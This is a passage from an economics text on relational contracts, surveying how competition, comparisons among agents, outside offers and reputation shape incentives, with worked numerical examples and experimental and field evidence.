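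He suggests that firms with several plants may transfer managers between them for this reason, even though doing so wastes the managers' local knowledge. Dividing ten periods into five postings of two periods each would lower the first bonus in the example from 12.5 to 8.5. Rotation works because the difficulty is specific to the job. It helps much less when the agent's own costs are hidden, since they follow him to the next posting and the firm still knows what it learned about them.

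Outside offers can remove an agent's reason to hide low costs. In the hidden-cost example, suppose another principal would hire the agent for the second job without knowing his costs. She would offer the one-shot terms, under which a low-cost agent keeps his rent. His first principal has to match that offer, so he loses nothing by revealing his costs, and the original bonus of 2 is enough. Kanemoto and MacLeod (1992), in *The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Secondhand Workers*, showed that competition for older workers can make efficient piece rates possible in this way. The other employers do not need to know how a worker performed, because they can offer terms that a low-cost worker will find more rewarding.

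But if the agent is hiding that his job is easy, no other employer will pay him for that. Robert Gibbons showed in 1987 that piece rates are always inefficient in this case. Kanemoto and MacLeod suggest that this may be why piece rates are common in farm work and sales but less so in manufacturing, where much depends on the employer's machines.

In the learning example, suppose it is uncertain how well the agent suits the work, and other employers can see his results. With two periods, shirking stops being profitable once an agent known to suit the work could earn 1.6 more per period elsewhere than one known not to suit it. Above that figure, the agent has a reason to look good, as in the career-concerns model.

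### Competition in the laboratory

Field evidence on the ratchet effect is scarce because researchers can rarely observe what a worker is hiding. Apart from case studies, Charness and colleagues knew of just one field study, on farm contracts, which found only limited signs of the effect. They therefore ran an experiment in France with 159 people, in which firms rented a food stand to workers.

One worker in three was talented, and the firm did not know which. A computer played the untalented workers. In the first stage the rent was 15, and a talented worker earned 35 by producing a lot or 22.5 by producing little. The firm saw his output and then chose a rent of 30 or 66 for a second stage, which lasted twice as long. A talented worker who produced a lot in that stage earned 70 under the low rent and 34 under the high one. He could therefore expect to earn 35 + 34 = 69 in total if he revealed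 his talent in the first stage, and 22.5 + 70 = 92.5 if he hid it.

In one version, each worker dealt with a single firm. The others had either two firms for each worker or two workers for each firm. Outside firms never saw what a worker had produced.

| | One firm per worker | Two firms per worker | Two workers per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talented workers who produced a lot in the first stage | 38% | 100% | 88% |
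| High rent after high output | 92% | 30% | 94% |
| High rent after low output | 12% | 5% | 46% |
| Talented worker's average earnings | 80.2 | 103.8 | 43.7 |

The 38% in the first column is good evidence of deliberate hiding, because the same workers produced a lot 93% of the time when the first stage was the whole game. Two earlier experiments found the effect weaker or slower to appear, probably because their games were more complicated. Even here, 4 of the 14 talented workers always produced a lot and paid a higher rent as a result.

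Competition between firms worked as Kanemoto and MacLeod had predicted. Some firms still tried to charge a talented worker the high rent, but he had at least one low offer in 97% of cases.

Competition between workers also ended most of the hiding, for a different reason. A worker who gave up income to look untalented could not count on being hired next. In theory, a firm that saw low output should always have turned to the other worker first. Only 37% did, but nearly half charged the high rent anyway, so hiding was seldom worth the lost income. Talented workers benefited little from their extra output, since firms took most of the gain and there was only one job for every two workers.

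## How should a principal use several competing agents over time?

A principal who employs several agents can compare their results, pay them as a group, or give the most successful ones more of her future business. In a one-shot contract, comparing agents is useful only if it helps her tell effort from luck. In a repeated relationship, agents can agree to slack together or keep one another working, and the principal's promise to one agent can depend on how she treats the others.

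### Comparing agents who meet once

Holmström showed in 1982 that an agent's pay should depend on a colleague's results only if the same luck affects them both. A salesperson's bad quarter is weaker evidence of slacking if everyone else also had a bad quarter. Relative performance evaluation pays an agent more when his peers do worse, and joint performance evaluation pays him more when they do better.

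Suppose the principal in the running example hires two agents with limited liability, each with his own project. If their luck is unrelated, she gains nothing by comparing them. *Team Incentives in Relational Employment Contracts* (Kvaløy and Olsen, 2005) shows that many schemes then cost the same. She can pay 8 for each success, or 10 to each agent if both succeed, or 40 to an agent who succeeds while the other fails. Each scheme gives the agents barely enough incentive to exert effort and has an expected cost of 6.4 per agent.

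Now suppose that in one period out of five the market is so good that both projects succeed even if nobody works. In other periods, a project succeeds with probability 0.75 with effort and 0.125 without, so the overall rates are still 80% and 30%. Neither agent can succeed alone in a good market, so a bonus for succeeding alone never rewards an agent for the market. A bonus of 32 is enough and costs 4.8 per agent. Individual bonuses still cost 6.4, and joint bonuses cost 6.93.

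Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen analyzed the purest form of comparison, the tournament, in 1981. Two agents each produce their effort plus some luck. The one who produces more gets W and the other gets L. When both make the same effort e, neither wants to change it if

(W − L) × g(0) = c′(e)

Here g is the probability density of the difference between the agents' luck, so g(0) measures how likely the contest is to be close. Extra effort changes who wins only when the contest is close. If each agent's luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, g(0) is 1/(2σ√π), and the efficient effort requires a prize gap of about 3.54σ. Luck that affects both agents equally cancels out of the comparison. Without such common luck, risk-averse agents are better off with piece rates, because a tournament exposes each of them to the other's luck as well as his own.

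### Agreements to slack

In a tournament, the agents would all gain by slacking together. With the bonus of 40 for succeeding alone and no common luck, each agent nets 2.4 if both work and expects 0.3 × 0.7 × 40 = 8.4 if both slack. They do better still by tossing a coin each period to decide who works. The worker nets 18.4 and the other gets 2.4, so each averages 10.4.

If the agents met only once, they could not rely on an agreement to both slack, because either could raise his payoff from 8.4 to 18.4 by working. If they meet every period and go back to working after a breach, the agreement holds when δ is at least 0.625. The coin-toss agreement holds at any positive δ, because the agent whose turn it is to slack would get 2.4 even if he worked, so he gains nothing today by breaking it.

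A larger bonus for succeeding alone does not always stop the agents from taking turns, because it also makes taking turns more profitable. Once δ reaches 0.4, no such bonus is large enough. The principal can stop them by also paying for joint success. With δ at 0.9, a bonus of 12 for succeeding alone must come with slightly more than 9.25 for each agent when both succeed. This costs her more than 7.84 per agent, compared with 6.4 for individual bonuses.

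### Letting agents police each other

Che and Yoo (2001), in *Optimal Incentives for Teams*, found that a principal can benefit from repeated contact between agents by paying them for joint success. In their model, the agents can see each other's effort, but the principal cannot. Each agent works as long as the other does, and if either slacks, both slack from then on.

If each agent gets B when both succeed, he keeps working if

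(0.64B − 4)/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.24B + δ/(1 − δ) × 0.09B

The left side is the value of always working. On the right, he slacks once while his colleague works, and then neither works again. The smallest bonus that satisfies the condition is

B = 8/(0.8 + 0.3δ)

| δ | Bonus if both succeed | Expected pay per agent | Agent's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.40 | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 8.42 | 5.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 7.48 | 4.79 | 0.79 |

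When the discount factor δ is 0.9, an agent who slacks gains 1.01 today but loses 0.11 in every later period, a loss that is also worth 1.01 today. His colleague's threat to stop working in response is credible because an agent whose colleague has stopped working has little chance of earning a bonus that requires two successes. Under relative pay the threat would be useless, since an agent benefits when his rival stops working.

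Joint pay can cost less than relative pay even when the agents share some luck. In the example with good markets, joint pay costs 6.03 per agent when δ is 0.9. Relative pay costs 4.8 if the agents do not collude, but any relative scheme that stops them from taking turns costs more than 6.4.

Arya, Fellingham and Glover made a similar argument earlier, in *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives*, about teams whose members repeat a task. They point out that a group measure gives each manager a reason to monitor the others and a way to punish them. But the agents in the example gain little from trusting each other. At a δ of 0.9, each nets 0.79 per period when both work and 0.67 when both slack, so an agent who doubts his colleague even slightly may not bother to work. This argument for joint pay also fails when agents cannot see each other's effort.

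Another argument for joint pay applies even when the principal and agents interact only once. In *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*, Kambhampati (2024) studied a principal who doesn't know every action open to her agents and chooses the contract with the best worst-case payoff for her. With two agents who can each succeed or fail, that contract pays each one more when the other succeeds, even though their luck is unrelated.

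### What comparison does to reputations

Employers also compare agents when deciding whom to hire or promote. Margaret Meyer and John Vickers showed in 1997 that these comparisons can weaken or strengthen implicit incentives, depending on what the agents have in common.

In the two-period career-concerns model, the reward for effort rose from 0.45 when employers could better separate work from luck, and fell when an aptitude test gave them direct information about ability. A colleague's results can also raise or lower the reward. It rises to 0.54 if the two agents' luck has a correlation of 0.8, but falls to 0.36 if their abilities have that correlation instead, perhaps because they trained together.

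The effects reverse when good results raise an agent's future targets instead of his future pay. If the principal can learn how easy the job is from other agents' results, she relies less on this agent's own results to set his targets, so the agent has less reason to hold back effort.

### Prize funds

Comparing agents also helps when no court can verify their results. James Malcomson pointed out in 1984 that a principal can make her promise credible by fixing the total she will pay and using her judgment only to decide who gets it.

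Suppose only the principal sees the two agents' results, but a court can verify that she has paid out a prize. She signs a contract to pay 16 each period to the agent who did better, with a coin toss if they tie. Slacking lowers an agent's chance of winning from 50% to 25%, so a prize of 16 is just large enough to make effort worthwhile. She saves nothing by misreporting the results, because she pays 16 whoever wins. Each agent's expected pay is 8, which leaves her 8 per agent. She would keep 9.6 per agent if a court could verify success, and 6 without effort.

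This works for a single meeting but can fail when the agents meet repeatedly. If both slack, each still expects 8 and saves the cost of effort. To stop them, the principal would have to raise the prize above 16/(1 − δ). The two agents' effort adds only 20 to expected output, so she can afford this only if δ is below 0.2.

Baldenius and Glover (2010), in *Relational Contracts With and Between Agents*, studied this problem for bonus pools whose size usually depends on how the team performs. In 2007, for example, the investment bank Bear Stearns set up a pool of up to $165 million for five senior executives, tied to the company's return on equity, with each executive limited to 30% of the pool. Baldenius and Glover found that if each agent's effort makes the other's more productive, the agents collude by always slacking, and if it makes the other's less productive, they take turns slacking.

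When agents might agree to slack, a bonus pool that does not depend on the team's results can be cheaper. If a project needs everyone's effort, an agent who breaks the agreement and works barely raises the project's chance of success. He gains little by doing so if a failed project pays nothing, but he can win a share of a fixed pool. Baldenius and Glover also suggest rotating people between jobs, which shortens their time together without shortening their relationship with the firm. In the later version by Baldenius, Glover and Xue (2016), also called *Relational Contracts with and Between Agents*, the best contract guarantees a minimum pool based on the team's verifiable result, and the principal may add to it.

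### Promises to everyone at once

A principal who breaks her word to one agent may lose the trust of the others. Levin (2002), in *Multilateral Contracting and the Employment Relationship*, showed that this risk can let her make credible promises that no single relationship could sustain.

If each agent cares only about his own treatment, every relationship has to support its own promise:

δ/(1 − δ) × (gain from agent i's effort) ≥ cost of agent i's effort, for each i

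If all of them stop trusting her after any breach, only the totals matter:

δ/(1 − δ) × (sum of the gains) ≥ sum of the costs

Suppose everyone can see effort and δ is 0.5. Success is worth 20 for the first agent and 12 for the second. Effort costs each agent 4 and adds 10 to the first agent's expected output and 6 to the second's, so the gains are 6 and 2. With separate promises, the principal can credibly offer the first agent up to 6, which is more than the 4 he needs, but she can offer the second only 2. With a joint promise she can offer 8 in total, just enough for both. This works only if the principal keeps the gains herself, so Levin finds that firms with strong bargaining power benefit most from joint promises.

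Joint punishment also favors relative pay, even when the agents' luck is unrelated. With individual bonuses of 8, the principal may owe 16 in one period. She could instead pay 13.33 to an agent who succeeds alone, or 6.67 each if both succeed. The expected cost is still 6.4 per agent, but she never owes more than 13.33 in one period. The table uses Kvaløy and Olsen's formulas to compare the discount factors at which the principal would keep each promise, assuming both sides see the results but no court can verify them.

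| Kind of pay | Lowest δ if success is worth 20 | Lowest δ if success is worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Relative | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Joint, with agents policing each other | 0.63 | 0.38 |

When success is worth 20, the principal's promises are credible only if the discount factor δ is fairly high, and then the agents are also patient enough to police each other. When success is worth 40, she would lose more by breaking her word, so her promises are credible even at lower discount factors, where policing works poorly. Kvaløy and Olsen conclude that relative pay should be more common where effort is more productive, which fits the use of promotion contests among senior staff. The figures for relative pay again assume no collusion, but Kvaløy and Olsen find that a collusion-proof version can still be the best contract if effort is productive enough.

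A promise to everyone is hard to change, because employees may take a justified layoff for a broken promise, and the firm then loses the trust of people it never meant to affect. Levin notes that IBM faced widespread discontent when it gave up its no-layoffs policy, as did Hewlett-Packard, which had made a similar commitment. He shows that a firm in an unstable business may do better by separating its workers into groups with different expectations. In the 1980s and 1990s, for example, Microsoft employed thousands of long-serving "permatemps" who wore orange badges instead of blue ones and were not invited to the company picnic. The president of a firm that supplied some of them said that this way nobody felt betrayed when the assignment ended.

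### Loyalty to insiders

Principals can also reward agents with future work. A buyer who gives each order to the cheapest supplier saves money today, but no supplier can then count on her future orders.

Board (2011), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Loyalty*, showed that a principal may do best to divide agents into insiders and outsiders and favor the insiders, even when an outsider is cheaper. Suppose she has to pay an agent 4 in advance for his effort, and he has no money of his own and could keep the payment without working. He will work only if he expects honesty to earn him future profits worth at least 4 today. She has to give him this rent only once, because each time she rehires him she can renew the old promise instead of adding a new one. Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Reward Design*, describes Board's contract as one in which the agent earns rent only in the first trade.

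The rent acts as an entry fee that the principal pays for each new insider. Suppose that in each period an agent is equally likely to be close or far away, that using a faraway agent costs her an extra 1.5 in transport, and that δ is 0.9. If her only insider is far away and an outsider is close, hiring the outsider saves her 1.5 now. It also saves her 1.5 in one later period out of four, when the first agent is far away and the second is close. Together these savings are worth about 4.9, which is more than the rent of 4. A third insider would save her only 3.2, so she stops at two. In the quarter of periods when both insiders are far away, she pays the extra 1.5 to use one of them even if an outsider is close.

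### Rewarding success with more work

The agents in Board's model are short of money. *The Allocation of Future Business* (Andrews and Barron, 2016) gives a different reason to allocate work by past performance, which applies even if suppliers can pay fines. The principal cannot commit to paying for success, and each supplier sees only his own dealings with her. If she cheats one supplier, the others carry on as before, so she loses only her future business with him. The most she can credibly promise him for a success is therefore the future surplus from his own work.

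Suppose there are two suppliers. In four periods out of five, both can do the job in the running example. In the rest, only one can, and each supplier is equally likely to be the one available. Each job done with effort produces a surplus of 12, and a supplier needs 8 more after a success than after a failure.

| How the principal allocates work | Lowest δ that sustains effort every time |
|---|---|
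| Equal shares, whatever happened before | 0.57 |
| To the able supplier who succeeded most recently | 0.44 |
| Equal shares, but suppliers see everything and punish her together | 0.40 |

Under the second rule, a supplier who succeeds can expect 90% of the work until his rival gets a chance and succeeds. This raises the surplus from his future work, so the principal can credibly promise him more. Andrews and Barron prove that when suppliers see only their own dealings and are equally productive whenever they can do the job, no other rule sustains full effort at a lower δ.

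Under this rule, the favored supplier keeps his position however often he fails, and loses it only when another supplier succeeds. The principal can punish failure with a fine or a lower price, so she does not need to take work away. But her reward for success is limited by the business still to come. Andrews and Barron compare this with case studies of Toyota, which favored suppliers that had done well, and Honda, which responded to poor performance with close scrutiny and extra shifts before withdrawing any business.

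These suppliers are often equally good, so the principal loses nothing by favoring one. If one were always slightly better, she would lose some efficiency by rewarding the others for past success. *Policies in Relational Contracts* (Barron and Powell, 2015) shows that she may still choose to bias later decisions toward agents who performed well.

### How many suppliers should bid?

Auctions help a buyer find the cheapest supplier, but more bidders leave each one with less to lose from being excluded from future auctions. Calzolari and Spagnolo (2009), in *Relational Contracts and Competitive Screening*, studied a buyer who cares about price and about quality that no court can verify. If a supplier delivers poor quality, she excludes it from later auctions.

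Suppose each supplier's cost, excluding the cost of good quality, is equally likely to be anything between 10 and 20 and changes every period. The lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. With n bidders, each expects to earn 10/(n(n + 1)) per period. At a δ of 0.9, a supplier provides good quality only if doing so costs no more than the future profits in the table.

| Bidders | Average price before quality | Future profits a supplier would lose |
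|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7 | 15 |
| 3 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 14.0 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 0.8 |

If good quality costs 4, the buyer can have at most four bidders. Compared with an auction among ten, she pays about 2.2 more for the basic product and another 4 for the quality, so limiting the bidders is worthwhile if she values the quality at more than about 6.2.

Calzolari and Spagnolo find that the buyer should use open auctions and discretionary bonuses when non-contractible quality matters little. When it matters more, she should restrict bidding to a group of loyal suppliers, and when it is crucial, she should deal with just one. She should also keep contracts short so that she can exclude a poor performer sooner.

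A small group of suppliers who meet often can also collude to raise prices. This is not always bad for the buyer, because higher profits give suppliers more to lose by providing poor quality. Calzolari and Spagnolo find that the buyer may even want suppliers to collude when quality is very important.

In a study of the German car industry, Calzolari, Felli and colleagues (2019) found that greater trust between buyers and suppliers went with better parts, more investment by suppliers and also more competition among them. The pattern held only for technologically simple parts. They explain it with a model in which greater trust makes suppliers willing to invest even when they face more rivals, so a buyer may not need to limit competition as much as the auction example suggests.

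### Paying an expert to train his rival

A principal sometimes needs one agent to help another who will later take his work. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (Kuang, Liu and Wei, 2025) studies an expert who can teach a novice at no direct cost but loses income as the novice improves. The principal gains more than the expert loses, so she could compensate him, but no court can verify the training, and she sees it only one period later. She would have no reason to pay him after he had taught everything, and he would have no reason to teach if she paid first.

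In the best arrangement, the expert teaches the principal gradually. He begins by teaching as much as he can without being paid in advance. Once the principal sees the result, she pays him for all the future income this lesson will cost him, and he gives another. She keeps paying because the next lesson is worth exactly as much to her as the payment.

Suppose a fully trained novice would earn the principal 6 more per period and cost the expert 4, with proportional effects for partial training. Each lesson must then be 4/(6δ) times as large as the one before, where δ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.9, the expert teaches 26% of what he knows in the first period, 19% in the second and 14in the third. The principal pays him 10.4 for the first lesson and 7.7 for the second. After ten periods the novice knows 95% of the job. The arrangement has a present value of 14 to the principal, compared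 with 18 if the expert could teach everything at once and trust her to pay. If δ is below two thirds, the expert teaches nothing.

In this example the novice eventually learns nearly everything, but Kuang and colleagues show that when gains and losses are not proportional to training, he may never reach that point. They compare the model with General Motors' 1997 joint venture with the Chinese carmaker SAIC. GM transferred technology over many years while the local government supported it with cheaper land, tax incentives and favorable treatment in procurement. SAIC launched its own brand in 2006, but by 2012 GM had still not shared some of its most valuable technology.

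Retirement makes the transfer of knowledge easier, because a well-trained novice cannot take work from an expert who has already left. In a version of the model where experts retire and novices replace them, the expert teaches everything he knows by the time he leaves. If a new expert is not fully trained, the principal must pay to bring him up to standard. The higher this cost, the more she would lose by breaking her promise to the old expert, so he can trust her with more of his knowledge sooner.

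## Does a competitive market strengthen or weaken long-term incentives?

A supplier who could lose an order to a rival has a reason to do good work, but he has little to lose by doing bad work if another buyer would hire him the next day. Competition among agents therefore strengthens long-term incentives, while competition among principals weakens them.

### What each side could earn elsewhere

In the running example, the surplus is 12 with effort and 6 after a breach. If the parties see only whether the project succeeded, they can sustain the pay gap of 8 when δ is at least 0.57.

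Suppose other principals now compete for agents, and one of them would leave this agent with a net gain of 3 per period even after a breach. His first principal could still find someone to do the job without effort, which is worth 6 to her. The outside surplus rises from 6 to 9, so the future gain from cooperating falls from 6 to 3. The promise now holds only if

3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 8

or δ ≥ 0.73. A pair with a δ of 0.65 could trust each other before the other principals arrived and no longer can, although their own work is as productive as ever. If the outside surplus were 11, they would need a δ of 0.89.

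When many agents are looking for work, each can expect to earn less elsewhere, which strengthens the threat of dismissal. But the promise of a bonus becomes weaker, because a principal who can hire an equally good agent tomorrow loses little by refusing to pay today's bonus. In 1998 MacLeod and Malcomson concluded that employers would rely on high wages when there is unemployment and on bonuses when workers are scarce.

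If both parties could immediately find new partners on equally good terms, no promise would hold at any δ, so starting again must leave them worse off. With δ at 0.9, their combined loss from starting again in the next period must be at least 8.89, since 0.9 × 8.89 ≈ 8. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's labor market, the loss comes from time spent out of work. In product markets, it can come from how firms set prices.

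### Paying extra for quality

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied markets in which buyers cannot judge a product until they use it. The firm is the agent, and its buyers are the principals. They argued that a high price can guarantee quality, because a firm that cheats loses the profits from future sales.

Suppose a good product costs 4 to make and a bad one costs nothing. Buyers pay in advance, discover the quality afterward, and never return to a firm that has sold a bad product. By cheating, the firm saves 4 now and loses a profit of p − 4 in every later period, where p is the price. It stays honest if

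δ(p − 4)/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, or p ≥ 4/δ

With δ at 0.9, the price must be at least 4.44. The premium of 0.44 acts as a bond that the firm forfeits if it cheats. This premium also equals the rent in the no-shirking condition when the principal catches every shirker.

If firms earn a profit of 0.44 in every period, others will want to enter. Joseph Stiglitz objected in 1989 that free entry should eliminate the premium, and with it the firms' reason to be honest. Fedele and Tedeschi (2014) explain the argument in *Reputation and Competition in a Hidden Action Model*. Suppose one firm in the example cuts its price to 4.10 for one period and then returns to 4.44. Buyers pay in advance, so today's price does not affect the firm's gain from cheating, and its future profits are as large as before. Buyers who work this out will trust the firm and switch to it. But every firm can do the same in every period,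 so firms never earn the premium.

One reply is that entry can be expensive even without legal barriers. In the example, a new firm can expect total profits worth 4.44. If it has to spend that much on things it could not resell, such as a sign or an advertising campaign, it makes no profit overall, but after spending the money it still has the future premium to protect. Klein and Leffler therefore saw such spending as a sign that a firm will probably keep its word.

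The firm could also give away its first product. It would lose 4 and recover exactly that much from later premiums, while a firm that planned to cheat once and disappear would gain nothing. Carl Shapiro modeled introductory losses of this kind in 1983.

Start-up losses limit entry by new firms, but established firms will still undercut each other unless buyers distrust low prices. If buyers expect a price of 4.10 to last, they know the firm's future profits are worth only 0.9, less than the 4 it could save by cheating. They therefore expect a bad product and stay away. In Fedele and Tedeschi's model, buyers reason this way, so a firm that cuts its price loses customers, and firms keep their premium.

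The disagreement is over whether buyers take a price cut to be temporary or permanent, and either belief can be rational. The question does not arise in models where buyers face switching costs, or where firms collude to punish any rival that cuts its price.

### Customers who leave after one failure

When results are noisy, a monopolist with a nearly perfect reputation is tempted to slack. Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, showed how competition can prevent this.

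In his model, many firms sell to many customers, who pay in advance. Good firms choose whether to work, and bad firms always slack. Customers see whether their own firm's product succeeded, and they can leave at no cost. All of a firm's customers get the same result.

Suppose the success rates are 80% with effort and 30% without, as in the running example, and one new firm in five is good. After ten successes in a row, customers are 99.98% sure that a firm is good. A failure lowers this only to 99.92%, which would matter little to a monopolist. But if other firms have succeeded eleven times and charge the same price, customers are 99.99% sure of those. They do slightly better by switching, so they all leave, even though the firm's reputation is still excellent.

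Hörner proves that if firms of the same age charge the same price and good firms always work, only firms that have never failed can keep their customers. An agreement among customers to forgive a single failure would not hold. Those who stayed would pay as much as the customers of a firm with a perfect record but think less of their own firm, so each of them would gain by moving.

This gives good firms the strongest possible reason to work, but it eventually drives them out of business. A good firm still fails one time in five, so only about 11% of good firms survive ten periods. Bad firms disappear much faster, so almost every older firm that fails is a good one that had bad luck. Its customers know this and leave anyway. Without customers, the firm looks the same as a newcomer, and newcomers make no profit on average, so it gains nothing by staying open.

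Prices keep newcomers from making a profit. If effort costs 4 per customer, a good firm makes the effort only if success is worth 8 more to it than failure, as in the one-shot contract. Any new firm, good or bad, could then expect the same rent of 2.4 per customer. The first price has to be −2.4 to remove this rent, so new firms pay people to try their product.

Older firms can charge more because customers trust them more. Prices rise just enough to leave customers indifferent between an old firm and a new one. The table gives the results when δ is 0.9.

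| Successes so far | Customers' confidence that the firm is good | Price | Number of customers (new firm = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | −2.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 40% | −0.4 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 64% | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 83% | 3.9 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 97% | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 99.98% | 5.6 | 31.1 |

Success brings a firm higher prices and more customers. The price eventually exceeds the cost of effort by 1.6, so firms earn a premium for quality even though entry is free.

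A bad firm cannot imitate an old one by charging the same price. Its customers know its record and would leave, and new customers would not trust a firm that charged so much but had no customers. Undercutting fails because prices are already at the lowest level that keeps good firms working hard, so customers assume a firm with a lower price is slacking. Hörner concedes that sophisticated customers could interpret the cut differently, so he does not fully answer Stiglitz's objection.

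The market has to meet some demanding conditions. In the example, fewer than 29% of new firms can be good. If more were, customers would have little reason to pay extra for a proven firm, and success would no longer be worth the effort. Switching also has to be very easy, since few customers would bother to move from a firm they trust 99.92% to one they trust 99.99%.

Customers can be more forgiving if firms cut their prices after a failure, as lawyers and athletes do after a bad year. The threat of losing customers is then weaker, so good firms will work hard only if the effort is a small burden. Good firms also do better if customers have different experiences of the same product. Only the dissatisfied customers leave, so a firm that has bad luck loses some of its business instead of all of it.

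When there are only two firms, customers who leave one have to go to the other. The threat of leaving is weaker if that firm is likely to lose them too, because they would then come back. Rob and Sekiguchi (2004), in *Reputation and Turnover*, studied such a market, in which the firm out of favor makes no effort and waits for its rival to fail. In the running example with δ at 0.9, if one buyer changes supplier after every failure, she has to pay 8.09 to make the current supplier work, compared with 6.49 if a supplier who failed lost her business for good.

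### How many rivals are too many?

Competition makes an honest reputation possible in Hörner's model but too expensive to maintain in others. *Imperfect competition and commitment* (Bar-Isaac, 2004) shows that the same market can move from one outcome to the other as rivals enter.

In his main model, only one firm is tempted to cheat, and its rivals always sell good products. Firms choose how much to produce, and customers do not treat prices or quantities as evidence of quality. If the firm ever sells a bad product, customers expect all its later products to be bad, but they may still buy them at a discount.

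Suppose a good product costs 0.1 more to make than a bad one, a bad one has 85% of its quality, and the firms' products are otherwise the same. Bar-Isaac's formulas then give these results:

| Rivals | Profit after being caught, as a share of honest profit | One-time profit from cheating, as a multiple of honest profit | Lowest δ that keeps the firm honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 1.2 | 0.68 |
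| 1 | 79% | 1.4 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 60% | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 15% | 2.8 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0% | 4.9 | 0.80 |

A monopolist has little to fear from a bad reputation, because its customers have nowhere else to go. With a few rivals, customers can leave, so the firm has more reason to be honest. With many rivals, a firm that cheats would lose all its future profits, but those profits are so small that losing them is a weak deterrent. Bar-Isaac points out that a firm may even want a rival to enter, because customers would then believe its promise of good quality.

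The increase in the required δ depends on customers ignoring prices. If they took a very low price as a warning, as they do in Hörner's model, prices might not fall so far.

### Two labor markets in the laboratory

The effect of competition is hard to separate in field data from everything else that changes when jobs become easier to find. Martin Brown, Armin Falk and Ernst Fehr therefore set up markets at two universities in Zurich and controlled the number of workers and firms.

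In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) had 10 workers compete for jobs at 7 firms. In *Competition and Relational Contracts* (2011), they had 10 firms compete for 7 workers. Each session lasted 15 periods. In each period, a firm could hire one worker at a fixed wage and ask for a level of effort. It could make its offer publicly to everyone or privately to one worker. The worker then chose an effort from 1 to 10. Each unit of effort was worth 10 to the firm, and the highest effort cost the worker 18.

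In the main version of the experiment, everyone kept the same identity number, so a firm could rehire a worker who had done well. In one control, the numbers changed at random every period, so no one could find the same partner again. In another, workers had to provide the effort the firm had asked for. The experiment involved 493 students.

| | Sessions | Average effort | Average wage | One-off trades | Trades in relationships of six or more periods |
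|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Too many workers** | | | | | |
| Fixed identities | 5 | 6.9 | 40.1 | 38% | 45% |
| Random identities | 4 | 3.3 | 24.3 | 92% | 0% |
| Enforced effort | 5 | 9.3 | 33.3 | 89% | 4% |
| **Too few workers** | | | | | |
| Fixed identities | 5 | 6.7 | 54.2 | 53% | 23% |
| Random identities | 5 | 4.9 | 41.6 | 91% | 0% |
| Enforced effort | 5 | 9.6 | 72.6 | 85% | 2% |

In both markets, people formed long relationships mainly when effort could not be enforced; otherwise, they hardly cared whom they traded with. Without enforcement, workers tried harder if they could keep the same employer, even when they could easily have found another. With fixed identities, effort fell sharply in the last few periods, as one would expect if workers had been protecting future pay, but there was no such fall with random identities.

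Workers in the second market could still lose by shirking and moving to another firm, because firms' private offers to their current workers averaged 53.8, while their public offers averaged 39.2. Firms may have offered strangers less because they trusted them less. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2008) reported in an earlier draft that firms expected more effort from workers they had employed for longer. The gap of 14.6 was smaller than the 23.5 in the market with too many workers, so workers lost less by switching.

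Firms were about equally willing to renew contracts whether jobs or workers were scarce, and offered renewal to about 80% of workers who had provided the effort requested. But workers accepted 98% of renewal offers when jobs were scarce and only 72% when workers were scarce. When they refused, they usually took another job that paid at least as much.

The share of trades in long relationships was about half as large when workers were scarce as when they were not. This difference is uncertain because relationship lengths varied a great deal between sessions. A test using session averages could not rule out that one-off trades were equally common in both markets.

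Average effort hardly changed, although the theory suggests that it should fall when workers can easily leave. Brown and colleagues attribute this to fairness. Competition raised wages, and many workers responded to higher wages with more effort even if they would never meet the firm again. The random-identity sessions support this explanation. Effort there averaged 4.9 when workers were scarce and 3.3 when they were plentiful, but workers responded to a given wage in much the same way in both cases. Competition mostly shifted gains from firms to workers. With fixed identities, firms' average profit per trade fell from 29 to 13, while workers' average gain rose from 29 to 44.

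How far this carries over to real jobs depends on how long workers remain grateful for a wage that every other employer also pays. Firms in the experiment could not pay bonuses after the work was done, so it could not test whether they would switch to bonuses when workers became scarce. Bentley MacLeod and Daniel Parent found that bonuses for young American workers are more common where the labor market is tight, but their data do not separate discretionary bonuses from guaranteed ones.

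### Coffee mills in Rwanda

Competition did more damage in Rwanda's coffee industry, where farmers and mills both have promises to keep. *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2020) studies the country's 214 mills in 2012. A typical mill buys freshly picked coffee cherries from about 400 small farmers. The cherries spoil within hours, so mills compete mainly with other mills nearby.

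Many farmers have no good way to borrow or save, so the mill does more than buy their crop. Before the harvest, it may lend them money or supply inputs such as fertilizer, and a farmer can cheat by selling his cherries to another mill. During the harvest, farmers may deliver cherries on credit in return for a second payment months later, and the mill can cheat by not paying. About a third of farmers who received second payments said a mill had defaulted on one. After the harvest, the mill may help with unexpected expenses.

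Macchiavello and Morjaria asked each mill's manager and five local farmers about these three practices. They averaged the farmers' answers and combined them, with equal weight, with the manager's answers into an index of relational contracts. Mills with a higher index had lower processing costs and used more of their capacity.

Comparing mills that have many rivals with mills that have few could be misleading, because new mills might open, for example, where existing ones treat farmers badly or where farmers are unusually skilled. The researchers needed a reason for rivals to be nearby that was unrelated to how the existing mill was run.

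They found one in an engineering model that a USAID program had developed in the early 2000s to identify good sites for mills. A site had to be outside protected land, in an area with at least 30,000 coffee trees, within 1 km of a road, and within 3 km of a spring that was 10 to 30 meters above it. Nobody had used the model to place mills, because the necessary maps did not exist. Macchiavello and Morjaria assembled the data and scored every square kilometer of the country.

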